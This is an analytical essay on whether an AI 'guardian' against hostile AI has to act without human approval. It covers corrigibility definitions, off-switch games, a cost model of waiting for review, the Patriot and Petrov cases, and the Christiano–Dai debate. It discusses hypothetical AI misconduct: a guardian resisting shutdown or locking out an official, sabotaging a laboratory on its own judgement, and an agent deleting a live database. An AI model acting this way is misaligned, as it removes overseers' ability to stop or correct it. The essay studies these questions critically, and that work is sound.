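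One of the officials wakes at 3.15, dislikes what she sees and tells the guardian to stop partway through the defence. On almost every notion of corrigibility it must obey, but it is less clear what stopping involves. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if the order arrives while it is putting up a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the AI may have to keep running for hours or days. A guardian halfway through replacing the passwords on a power company's network would face the same problem. In Harms's example, a servant told to stop while painting a car asks whether she may put the paint away first, then does as her master says.

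It is also unclear how far the guardian may argue. With 16 copies running at 3.15, it could truthfully tell the official that there will be 1,024 by 3.45 if nobody intervenes. She needs to know this, but it is also the fact most likely to persuade her to keep the guardian switched on. The 2015 conditions forbid manipulation but don't specify when choosing to mention a true fact counts as manipulation. Harms's servant shuts down without protest when she is confident that her master already knows what will be lost. A guardian that copied the servant would presumably tell a half-awake official once and then stop arguing.

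**The link to the officials goes dead.** Under the 2015 conditions, the guardian should try to repair the link, but they don't require it to stop fighting in the meantime. The instruction-following guardian would presumably continue with its last orders. If its master dies, or disappears without explanation for an extended period, Harms's AI servant finishes its current order, tries to leave a note and makes itself dormant. A rival that knew this could make such a guardian dormant by cutting a cable and waiting. The 2026 method for making goals corrigible has the opposite weakness. It makes an AI accept changes requested through designated channels, so an AI whose channels are down would receive no requests and could go on acting for as long as nobody could reach it.

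The guardian might also cut the officials' link to it. The quickest way to stop a program spreading over a network is to take the network down, and the officials' command to stop may travel over that network. In this case the defence does conflict with the 2015 definition, since the guardian would be destroying the officials' ability to shut it down. The builders can easily avoid this by giving the officials a separate line or by stationing a person next to the machines who can switch them off.

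**The guardian sees a better objective.** While protecting the data centres, it traces the program to a careless laboratory and predicts a dozen more escapes. Sabotaging the laboratory would prevent more harm than guarding buildings. Harms's guardian would tell the officials and go back to guarding. The servant in his example thinks of the people around the world dying of preventable causes, and mentions them to her master rather than setting off to save them. Herd's guardian would do much the same, unless its orders were to do the right thing. Read literally, the 2015 conditions would let the guardian sabotage the laboratory, then confess and let the officials rewrite the guardian. Few people would say that the officials had been in control. Asking first would also have added little risk, because the further escapes might come over months and asking would take hours.

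None of these writers worked through these exact cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Soares and colleagues | Harms | Christiano | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials asleep during an attack | May act, but must not deceive them about it | May take small, reversible steps while trying to wake them | May do what they would endorse on reflection | May do what its orders clearly cover |
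| Shutdown order in mid-defence | Must stop, though how is unsettled | Must stop, after asking how if an abrupt halt would do damage | Disputed | Must stop, and may check what they meant |
| Link goes dead | May continue, but must try to restore the link or report the fault | Finishes its current order, then goes dormant if the silence lasts | May continue as they would endorse on reflection | Continues with its last orders |
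| Better objective appears | May adopt it if it is honest and lets them change it back | Must tell them and leave the choice to them | May adopt it only if they would endorse that on reflection | Must not adopt it, unless they told it to use its own judgement |

Premise 4 is false under the 2015 definition of corrigibility, because a guardian can act on its own judgement in all four cases and remain corrigible if it stops when told. The premise is close to true under Harms's notion, because a guardian that took any large step on its own judgement would break the rule that defines that notion.

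### When correction comes too late

A defender of premise 4 can accept all of this and reply that the 2015 definition protects the wrong thing, because a right to correct the guardian is useless if an irreversible action is over before anyone can exercise it. Suppose the guardian releases Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines at 3.10, and they finish before the officials have agreed on what to ask. The guardian reports truthfully what it did, keeps its off switch in good repair and lets the officials rewrite it however they like. It meets all four conditions, and the officials have every power over it that Soares and colleagues ask for, but nothing they do to the guardian will bring the chips back.

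Harms anticipates this by distinguishing correcting an AI's design from correcting its actions. If people can change the design but not the actions, he expects the AI to be insufficiently obedient and cautious, and to leave people out of its decisions. The 2015 conditions are mostly about the design. They keep the system open to change but include almost nothing about keeping the world open to change.

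Later corrections are still useful when the same kind of decision recurs. If the officials dislike how the guardian treated the hospital on Monday, they can change its priorities before Tuesday, so a bad rule lasts only one night. A pivotal act happens once, so anything they learned from it would come too late. The reply is therefore strongest against the kind of guardian Yudkowsky has in mind, and weaker against one that keeps watch for years.

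A critic of premise 4 may answer that waiting is irreversible too, because the rival keeps copying itself while the guardian waits and the officials can't undo those thirty minutes. This is a good reason not to assume that inaction is safe. But the officials chose the rule that made the guardian wait and can be held accountable for it, whereas the decision to act would have been the guardian's alone.

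The reply also applies to undramatic acts that look easy to reverse, such as unplugging a cable. If a patient dies because her doctors couldn't see her records between 3.00 and 3.30, the officials can't undo her death by reconnecting the hospital, rewriting the guardian or turning it off for good.

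## Reaction speed and the cost of waiting for approval

If the guardian cuts the hospital's network link without asking, it may kill a patient over a false alarm, but if it waits for the officials to wake up, it may let a hostile program through. Under premise 5, that a guardian which waits for approval loses to a rival that doesn't, lateness is the more serious mistake, and under premise 2 people often can't answer quickly enough to prevent it. Whether lateness is worse depends on how sure the guardian is, how good the officials' judgement is and how fast they can give it. Researchers have worked out parts of this mathematically, starting with a puzzle with no time pressure.

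### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering a single action and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, tell her what it wants to do and wait for her to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off. It wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is, whereas she knows. The action is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth zero.

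A rational human allows the action if U, its value to the human, is positive and presses the off switch if U is negative. A robot that waits for the human's decision therefore still takes the good actions but avoids the bad ones it would have taken by acting straight away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it expects the human to use it to prevent mistakes.

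Soares and colleagues only managed to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. The robot in the off-switch game prefers to keep the button working, because it treats a press as information about what the human wants. If the button were triggered at random, the robot would have no reason to wait.

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, illustrates it with a hotel booking, an example that Neth (2025) borrows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive room for Alice. As far as he knows, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the room is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

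If Rob is more confident and puts the value somewhere between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by half a point. If he were certain that she wanted the room, he would gain nothing by asking.

### When the answer may be wrong or late

Alice always gives the right answer in this version, and gives it instantly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and show that what the robot gains by waiting is

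σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, so its slope π′ measures how closely her answers follow the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. Waiting helps when the robot is very unsure and the human's answers are informative. It stops helping when the robot already has a strong expectation about the action's value and she is likely to overrule it for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

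*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

Suppose Alice's answer occasionally misleads Rob, because the line is bad or because she is lying to him or to herself. Neth shows that when Rob is confident about the room, an error rate above about 1.2% is enough to make him book without asking. By the same method, the threshold is about 31% when Rob is unsure.

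The example can also include delay. If somebody else might take the room before Alice replies, the confident Rob should book without asking once the chance of losing it passes about 1.2%, while the unsure Rob should keep asking until that chance reaches 44%. Delay is therefore most likely to make an AI skip approval when it is confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. A guardian AI that had already met this kind of hostile program a hundred times would gain little by waiting for five tired officials to approve its response.

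The builders could make the AI less sure of itself so that it asked for approval more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with more doubt than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Neth adds that some designs that sound cautious could make the AI ask less often. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid asking because it gives more weight to the risk of a misleading answer than an AI that goes by the average outcome would.

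Asking also takes effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (the framework behind the off-switch game), describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question takes effort, the robot's best policy is sometimes to act without asking, though it still stops if someone tells it to. People also judge long plans badly. The post discusses having them approve each small step instead, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the plan. If the guardian's plan had 3,000 steps, an official who spent one minute on each would need 50 hours.

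All these results assume that the AI wants what is best for the human, so they are not much help to officials who are unsure of its aims. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. In its model, the AI chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, but her oversight has an effect only if the AI asks. Ryan Carey argued early on that relying on the AI's good aims was too much. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing his reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, says it is worth looking for systems that obey a shutdown command on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works, rather than that all the AI's beliefs about human wishes are correct. If that module worked, the guardian would stop when told to, even if it was confident, mistaken and in a hurry.

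### What waiting costs: an illustration

The 3 a.m. problem needs a clock and two kinds of mistake. The model below has both, but it is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out nearly everything else. When the guardian receives an alert:

- p is the probability that the alert is real.
- L is the cost of a successful attack.
- C is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- r is the probability that human reviewers catch a false alarm. They always approve a response to a real one.
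- q is the probability that a real attack finishes before the review does.

If the guardian acts at once, it stops every real attack and pays C for every false alarm. Its average cost per alert is (1 − p)·C. If it waits, it pays L whenever a real attack beats the review, and C whenever the reviewers let a false alarm through, for an average of p·q·L + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C. Subtracting one from the other, acting at once is better when

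p·q·L > (1 − p)·r·C.

The left side is the harm done by delay, and the right side is the harm that review prevents.

Suppose that one alert in ten is real, a successful attack does 100 units of harm, and reviewers catch nine false alarms in ten. The condition becomes 10q > 0.81C. If acting on a false alarm does 10 units of harm, the guardian should act at once only when the attack has more than an 81% chance of beating the review. If it does 1 unit, the threshold falls to 8.1%. If it does 100, the threshold would be 810%, which is impossible to meet, so waiting is always better. The table gives the threshold for q at other values of p, with L and r unchanged.

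| Share of alerts that are real | False alarm costs 1 | False alarm costs 10 | False alarm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | Always wait | Always wait |
| 10% | 8.1% | 81% | Always wait |
| 50% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |

The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of about a hundred, and none of that difference comes from the speed of the attack, which is reflected in q. Premise 5 is only about q. Even if an attack would always finish before the review, that is no reason to act at once when nearly all alerts are false and the response does a lot of damage.

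The model favours reviewers by assuming they never reject a response to a real attack. If they wrongly reject one real alert in ten, the threshold for an action costing 10 falls only from 81% to 79%, but the threshold for an action costing 1 disappears. The guardian should then act at once, even if the reviewers are awake and have plenty of time, because their mistakes would do more harm than the false alarms they catch.

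### Cheap and reversible actions

A low C is therefore the best argument for letting a guardian act alone. Actions that people can undo usually have a low C, because the damage lasts only until somebody undoes them. If the guardian disconnects an ordinary office building by mistake, an engineer can reconnect it in the morning. C must also include any harm done in the meantime, as with the hospital's records.

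*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) arrives at a similar division using a different model, in which the human and the AI each know something that the other doesn't. A woman wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system. Only her AI assistant knows which system its code was written for. New code crashes an old computer, for a loss of 5. Old code on a new computer simply fails, for a loss of 1. Code that matches the system gains 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one.

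The pair average 1 point if the assistant always asks before running anything, and 1.75 if it runs old code unasked and asks only about new code. The assistant could be wrong about either kind of code, but a mistake with old code does little damage. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask, and that if the human knows everything the AI knows, it can always leave the decision to her. The 3 a.m. scene falls between these cases, because the guardian can see the network traffic but one of the officials may know that a contractor is running a test that night.

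In cyber defence, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives two examples of actions suitable for advance approval: slowing down a burst of attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and isolating a machine that is sending out data. A responsible person decides beforehand which actions of this kind the software may take, and staff check them afterwards. The paper also recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The instruction didn't prevent the deletion, which looked final, but people recovered the data from a stored snapshot. How far people should extend such permissions depends on more than how much damage a mistake would do.

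### Patriot: automatic fire and three deaths

Armed forces have dealt with this trade-off for decades. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile system among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

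John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers tolerated a high risk of error because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting one takes too many steps in too little time for people to do it manually.

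In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that the ballistic missiles did no damage and killed nobody. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that these were two of the eleven engagements by American units, or 18%.

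The first was a British Tornado, returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure that the Tornado's crew couldn't see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had little information from other units. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

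People made that decision, and they followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news release, reports that investigators found no negligence. But the crew's instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, so their review could catch very few false alarms. In the model's terms, r was close to zero, and such a review adds almost nothing however much time the crew has.

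After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before the system fired. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries below him were in automatic mode, he had unknowingly given approval to fire. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

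Nine of the eleven engagements were against real missiles, so the model's p was about 82% among the alerts that led crews to fire. If missing a missile is as bad as downing an aircraft, and a good review would catch 90% of false alarms, firing at once is better when the missile has more than a 20% chance of arriving before the review ends. A ballistic missile minutes from impact easily meets that condition. The case for firing at anti-radiation missiles was far weaker. The one that an American crew engaged was actually the Tornado, and the British inquiry thought the computer's criteria were far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missile engagements, so even a tiny error rate would eventually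 kill somebody. It recommended more control by operators.

Identification remains difficult. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a US Navy ship shot down a friendly Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely. The published findings on the 2003 losses attribute them to coalition faults and procedures and mention no Iraqi deception. A rival that had studied Patriot's criteria might have sent something that looked like a missile whenever a friendly aircraft passed.

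### Petrov and the small attack

Paul Scharre opens *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with the night of 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a commercial airliner. Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. He told them it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He was right, and the cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

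Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite system could not take this into account. Unlike the Patriot crews, he distrusted his new warning system and had some idea of what a real attack would look like.

Waiting was also far easier to justify than in most emergencies. Acting on a false alarm would have started a nuclear war, so C was at least as large as L. Acting on a real one wouldn't have saved the cities under attack, because a retaliatory launch doesn't stop incoming missiles. At best, the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles before American ones destroyed them. In the model, a fast response prevents the whole loss, but here it would have prevented very little of it.

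Petrov's success is a poor guide to how often human judgement would work. People tell the story because he was right, and an officer who had followed the procedure and passed the warning on might have been wrong. His reasoning would also be easy to exploit, because a rival that knew the defenders discounted small attacks could start with a small one.

### Halts, patches and a July break-in

People can also avoid a rushed decision by making it beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices have moved by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. The pauses gave people time to think but didn't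 always calm them, and on 16 March the index still finished about 12% down.

A known threshold can also change how people behave before they reach it. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when its main index fell 5% and a closure at 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits and closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell for fear of being locked in, and the regulator suspended the scheme that day. These were ordinary investors who were not trying to break the exchange. A halt on an exchange also stops everybody at once, whereas a guardian that pauses its own data centres leaves its rival running elsewhere.

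Some security work needs no approval because the results are easy to check. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams' software had to find and repair security flaws without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that the programs found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

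This is good evidence that software can do a substantial part of a defender's work alone, but weaker evidence about speed. The planted flaws stayed in place while the programs looked for them, and nobody was trying to exploit them. In the model's terms, q was zero, so a human could have checked every repair before it went live, and the only loss would have been time.

DARPA's earlier contest, in 2016, did pit machines against each other, and they attacked and repaired software within seconds. The winner then entered a tournament against human hackers and finished last. Automated tools have improved a great deal in the ten years since and narrowed the gap with human experts, but the result is still a useful warning that speed may not protect a machine against more inventive opponents.

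The Hugging Face break-in is the closest of these cases to the 3 a.m. scene, and the delay there came from recognising the problem, not from waiting for approval. Later accounts have the attack lasting only from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a day before its public statement, that its own agents were probably responsible. A half-hour wait for permission would have added about 1% to a two-day attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

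A defender of premise 5 can reply that the attackers were a by-product of an evaluation and weren't racing the defenders for control. A rival that expected people to respond would try to finish before they noticed, and each stage it completed in seconds would leave reviewers less to save. That is plausible, but it is at least as strong a reason for faster detection as for removing the approval loop, because being able to act alone doesn't help a guardian until it knows that something is wrong.

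### Decoys

The share of alerts that are real is fixed in the model, but a rival can change it. Suppose one alert in ten is real, acting on a false alarm does 10 units of harm, a successful attack does 100, and real attacks always finish before the review. The guardian acts at once, because waiting would allow an average of 10 units of harm per alert from attacks, while review would prevent only 8.1 from false alarms. The rival then adds three harmless decoys for every real attack, so that each real alert comes with 12 false ones. Over those 13 alerts, acting at once does 12 × 10 = 120 units of harm. Waiting leads to 112: 100 from the attack and 12 from the false alarms that reviewers miss. A guardian that follows the model's rule will go back to asking permission, and every real attack will then succeed.

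A rival finds it much harder to deter the guardian from acting when a mistaken action does little harm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the rival needs 103 decoys for each real attack to make the guardian start waiting for approval. But the rival might prefer to send exactly 100, so that the guardian still acts at once every time. The real attacks would all fail, but each would come with 109 false alarms, which together would do 109 units of harm, more than the 100 that a successful attack would have done.

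The guardian can learn to recognise decoys, and the decoys may help it find whoever sent them. It can also switch to a milder response, which lowers C, or ask about a random sample of alerts to keep track of how many are false. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives reason to doubt that the guardian can reliably recognise decoys. Attackers can design inputs that fool an automated detector, and an input that fools one AI model often fools others with a similar structure, so a network guarded by copies of one system could fail everywhere at once. Requiring approval doesn't remove the problem, because decoys also use up the officials' time, which slows the review and raises q. Attackers can target the officials in other ways too, but even a guardian that never consults them can lose to a rival that understands how it decides.

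### A rival that may win anyway

The model also assumes that a prompt response always stops a real attack. The historical cases can't show how often a guardian's response would work, because none involved an opponent much cleverer than the defender. If the response works with probability s, the guardian should act at once when p·q·s·L > (1 − p)·r·C. In the earlier case, one alert in ten is real, a false alarm does 10 units of damage and the attack always beats the review. If the response works 80% of the time, the expected benefit of acting at once is 8 and the expected damage from false alarms is 8.1, so the guardian should wait.

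A stronger rival attacks faster, which raises q, but responses are also less likely to succeed, which lowers s, so greater strength doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for speed. In this example q is already at its maximum, so any further increase in the rival's strength weakens the case for acting at once.

People who find premise 5 convincing would probably put L far higher than 100, because they are worried about an attack that ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a hostile AI. If L is a million, the loss from a false alarm is 100, and only one alert in a thousand is real, then acting at once is better whenever the attack has more than a 9% chance of succeeding before the review ends. With a loss that large, even a small chance of disaster can outweigh the harm from false alarms, so almost any delay looks reckless.

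With the same numbers, the guardian would act on alerts that it believed were 99.9% likely to be false. Each false alarm would do 100 in damage, so the guardian would do about 100,000 in damage for every real attack it stopped. On these assumptions that would be worthwhile, but the result depends entirely on L, on the estimate that one alert in a thousand is real, and on C staying at 100. If the response were sabotaging a foreign laboratory, a false alarm could start a war, and C might be nearly as large as L. Somebody has to choose these numbers before an alert arrives, or leave the guardian to choose them.

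## Strategic initiative and competition with less constrained rivals

Suppose the officials have three months to answer the guardian instead of half an hour. The guardian has traced the self-copying program to a rival that buys companies, hires people and hides copies of itself in dozens of countries, and proposes a 3,000-step campaign to defeat this rival. Some steps look pointless and a few look harmful, such as leaving an infected server alone until March. The officials can read the whole plan and ask as many questions as they like, but they still can't tell whether it would work, because judging it would take about as much strategic skill as the guardian has.

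Human reviewers may reject sound moves that look strange to them. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A panel of professionals with a veto might well have rejected the move. Long plans may contain many such moves. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound but strange steps, a sound plan with 20 such steps has only about a 36% chance of passing review unchanged.

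Extra time doesn't fix this part of premise 2, and it gives premise 5 a second meaning. A rival with no reviewers can still use all its strange moves, so it could win even a contest with no time pressure.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Well-meaning people might still keep up with less constrained rivals. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examines the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". This is influence that is useful for many goals, such as money and computing power. The humans would have capable AIs to plan for them. If the assumption holds, the officials' guardian would find the same campaign as a hostile AI in its position, and run it on the officials' behalf.

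The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. Nothing is stolen in this argument, and Christiano likewise imagines the guardian using whatever procedure the rival used to find its strategy, rather than spying on the rival and copying it. The analogy also calls for caution, because the mathematical argument proves that a strategy exists without revealing it. Mathematicians knew that the first player can always win the board game Hex decades before anyone could describe how to do it on even a modest board.

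If people with good aims control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%, they can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rival. If each group follows the rival's strategy, together they can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. That is a good result if the rival only wants a share. But if 1% of the world's resources is enough to release an engineered disease, everyone else may still die. A guardian has to stop the attack, and having a proportional share of influence doesn't guarantee that it can.

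Christiano discusses many ways in which the assumption could fail, and several apply to a guardian:

- Developers can more easily build AIs and institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. A rival can count the machines it has captured, but nobody can measure "a safe world that people still run" so neatly.
- People have to stay alive and sane to decide what their influence is for, so the guardian must spend effort protecting them.
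- A rival can threaten to destroy things that the guardian's side values, and use the threat to bargain.
- A small group gains as much as everyone else from avoiding extinction but has less reason to pay for it, so it may take more risks.

Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai answered that some people do want to kill everyone and could build AIs with that goal, and Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage. Christiano still considered the strategy-stealing assumption mostly true, but reading his essay persuaded one reviewer that it was mostly false.

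### Christiano and Dai on human mistakes

In the discussion that followed the essay, Dai argued that the assumption conflicts with corrigibility because people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, especially if hostile AIs are ready to exploit the errors. One such mistake is rejecting a complicated strategy because it is hard to understand. For example, an official might strike out step 412 of the AI's plan, buying a small chip supplier, because it seems irrelevant, and a rival might then buy the supplier.

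Christiano replied that Dai was reading people's wishes too narrowly. He meant an AI that serves a wish more like making money and staying in control of a company and its profits, rather than one that starts a car company because its owner has heard that car companies are profitable. An AI serving the broader wish can plan as cleverly as its rivals, whatever its owner believes about cars.

Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AIs that did only what their users would approve of or tell them to do. Christiano replied that these were methods for one stage of training, and that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter one. He also said that the preferences that count are the ones people would have on reflection, meaning roughly after thinking things through. Because people in a complicated fight can't tell whether they are still in control, he concluded that their wish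 to stay in control has to refer to control as they would judge it on reflection.

Other readers found it unclear what counts as a short-term preference. Issa Rice listed six ways in which a preference could be "short-term", including how far ahead it looks and how much thought the person has given it. Abram Demski worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people junk food, since they like the taste and avoid it only for long-term reasons. Christiano answered that people judge what happens in the near future partly by its later consequences.

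Dai then compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He could see that his opponent was getting better positions, but he wouldn't know how to respond. He could only hand every move to his own AI, which would play to win and ignore any ideas he had about how to do it.

Christiano suggested that an AI could get into a good position to influence the world and later ask the user how to use that position. A guardian could collect computing power, allies and information, and leave the larger questions to the officials. This works well in a contest over resources but less well for a stabilising task, because the guardian must eventually use what it has collected, and the officials must then judge the kind of campaign they couldn't judge at the start.

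### A hand on the off switch

Dai also raised the case of a person who is trying to switch the AI off. The 2015 work on corrigibility aimed to ensure that someone could always stop the AI by pressing the button. An AI of Christiano's kind might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the person would on reflection want it to keep running, and resist her attempt to stop it. If the official who wakes at 3.15 ordered such a guardian to stop, it might lock her out of the machine room for what it believed was her own good.

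Christiano accepted that terms such as "shut down" and "remain in control" have to mean what people would mean by them on reflection, and that people might on reflection prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. If an AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough to follow this debate, he expected it to be right on average when it decides not to be corrigible. But he added that people may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they wouldn't want it on reflection, to guard against errors. Dai replied that an AI could correctly learn that its user wants to be able to correct it and still reason badly about what she would want on reflection, or reason about the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the AI has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought the plan was most likely to fail there.

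On this account, the off switch works when the guardian thinks the officials would, on reflection, want it to work. That is a weak safeguard, because people want an off switch mainly for the times when the AI's confidence isn't justified. A guardian that disobeys only when it is at least 95% sure the officials would thank it later will be wrong, on average, at most one time in 20, but only if its confidence is justified. A guardian that had wrongly learned that the officials would sacrifice any hospital to win could be confident every time, and could treat their protests as evidence that they hadn't thought hard enough.

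Enforcing corrigibility in every case, as Christiano suggests, restores the guarantee, but the guardian will then obey mistaken orders to stop, which is part of what Dai warned about. Even so, a right to stop the guardian hampers it much less than a right to approve every step, just as Dai's chess player can delegate every move and still resign the game. If officials wrongly stop one sound campaign in ten, the guardian loses 10% of its sound campaigns. If they must approve 20 strange steps in each campaign and wrongly reject one step in 20, they will alter about 64% of the sound campaigns.

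Superhuman plans are hard to judge, which is a good argument against requiring human approval for each step but a much weaker one against an off switch. An off switch can't help, though, if people notice the worst step only after the AI has finished it, and a rival may try to trick officials into using the switch.

The officials may also be able to judge a plan that they couldn't have made. Rice distinguished plans whose reasoning a person can follow unaided from plans that a person can evaluate with help from AI assistants. In Dai's version, an evaluation could be a procedure that scores a plan, even if the person running it never understands the whole plan. People who can't solve a sudoku can still check the answer in a minute. A strategy is much harder to check, because its success depends on how an intelligent opponent responds, and nobody can rehearse the full campaign against a real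 opponent. The officials would have to trust that AI assistants that did well on small, harmless examples would also do well on a large, dangerous one.

### The security guard and the parents

Dai's chess player can't compete at chess but can still decide what he is playing for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point more generally in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things people value. If parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' care for the children directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will make human labour wildly uncompetitive, but human values could still compete if they directed the AI's labour.

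Parents who hire a guard don't have to know how to fight. Similarly, the officials could be worse than the rival at every skill and still win through their guardian. Carlsmith calls this vision weird and sees many problems with it. One difficulty is that employers need to know whether their guard is good at the job. The parents can see in the morning that their children are safe, but they learn little about the guard if nobody tried to break in. If a guardian faces one serious attack in ten years, the nine quiet years give almost no evidence of how good it is.

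Carlsmith then asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if the AI pursued them perfectly. He sets aside competition that hurts everyone, such as an arms race, because the competitors have a reason to coordinate to avoid it. He is more worried about rivals that don't care about what the others are trying to save. His extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

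He also mentions more ordinary disadvantages. The table lists six of them, how each applies to the 3 a.m. scene, and whether a guardian would escape it by acting on its own good values instead of answering to the officials. The second and third columns are inferences from his list.

| Disadvantage | In the 3 a.m. scene | Would autonomy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral limits on methods | The rival lies and the guardian won't | No |
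| Harm caused by the most competitive strategy | The fastest defence cuts off several hospitals | No |
| Vulnerable people to protect | The guardian has to keep patients alive, while the rival needs only machines | No |
| More concern about values changing over time | The guardian checks that each program it creates shares its aims, while the rival copies itself freely | Partly, because its programs would no longer have to answer to the officials |
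| Values that are harder to persuade people of | The rival tells an official whatever she wants to hear | No, if the guardian is honest |
| More reflection and caution | The rival acts while the guardian and the officials consider the risks | Partly, because the guardian would still consider them itself |

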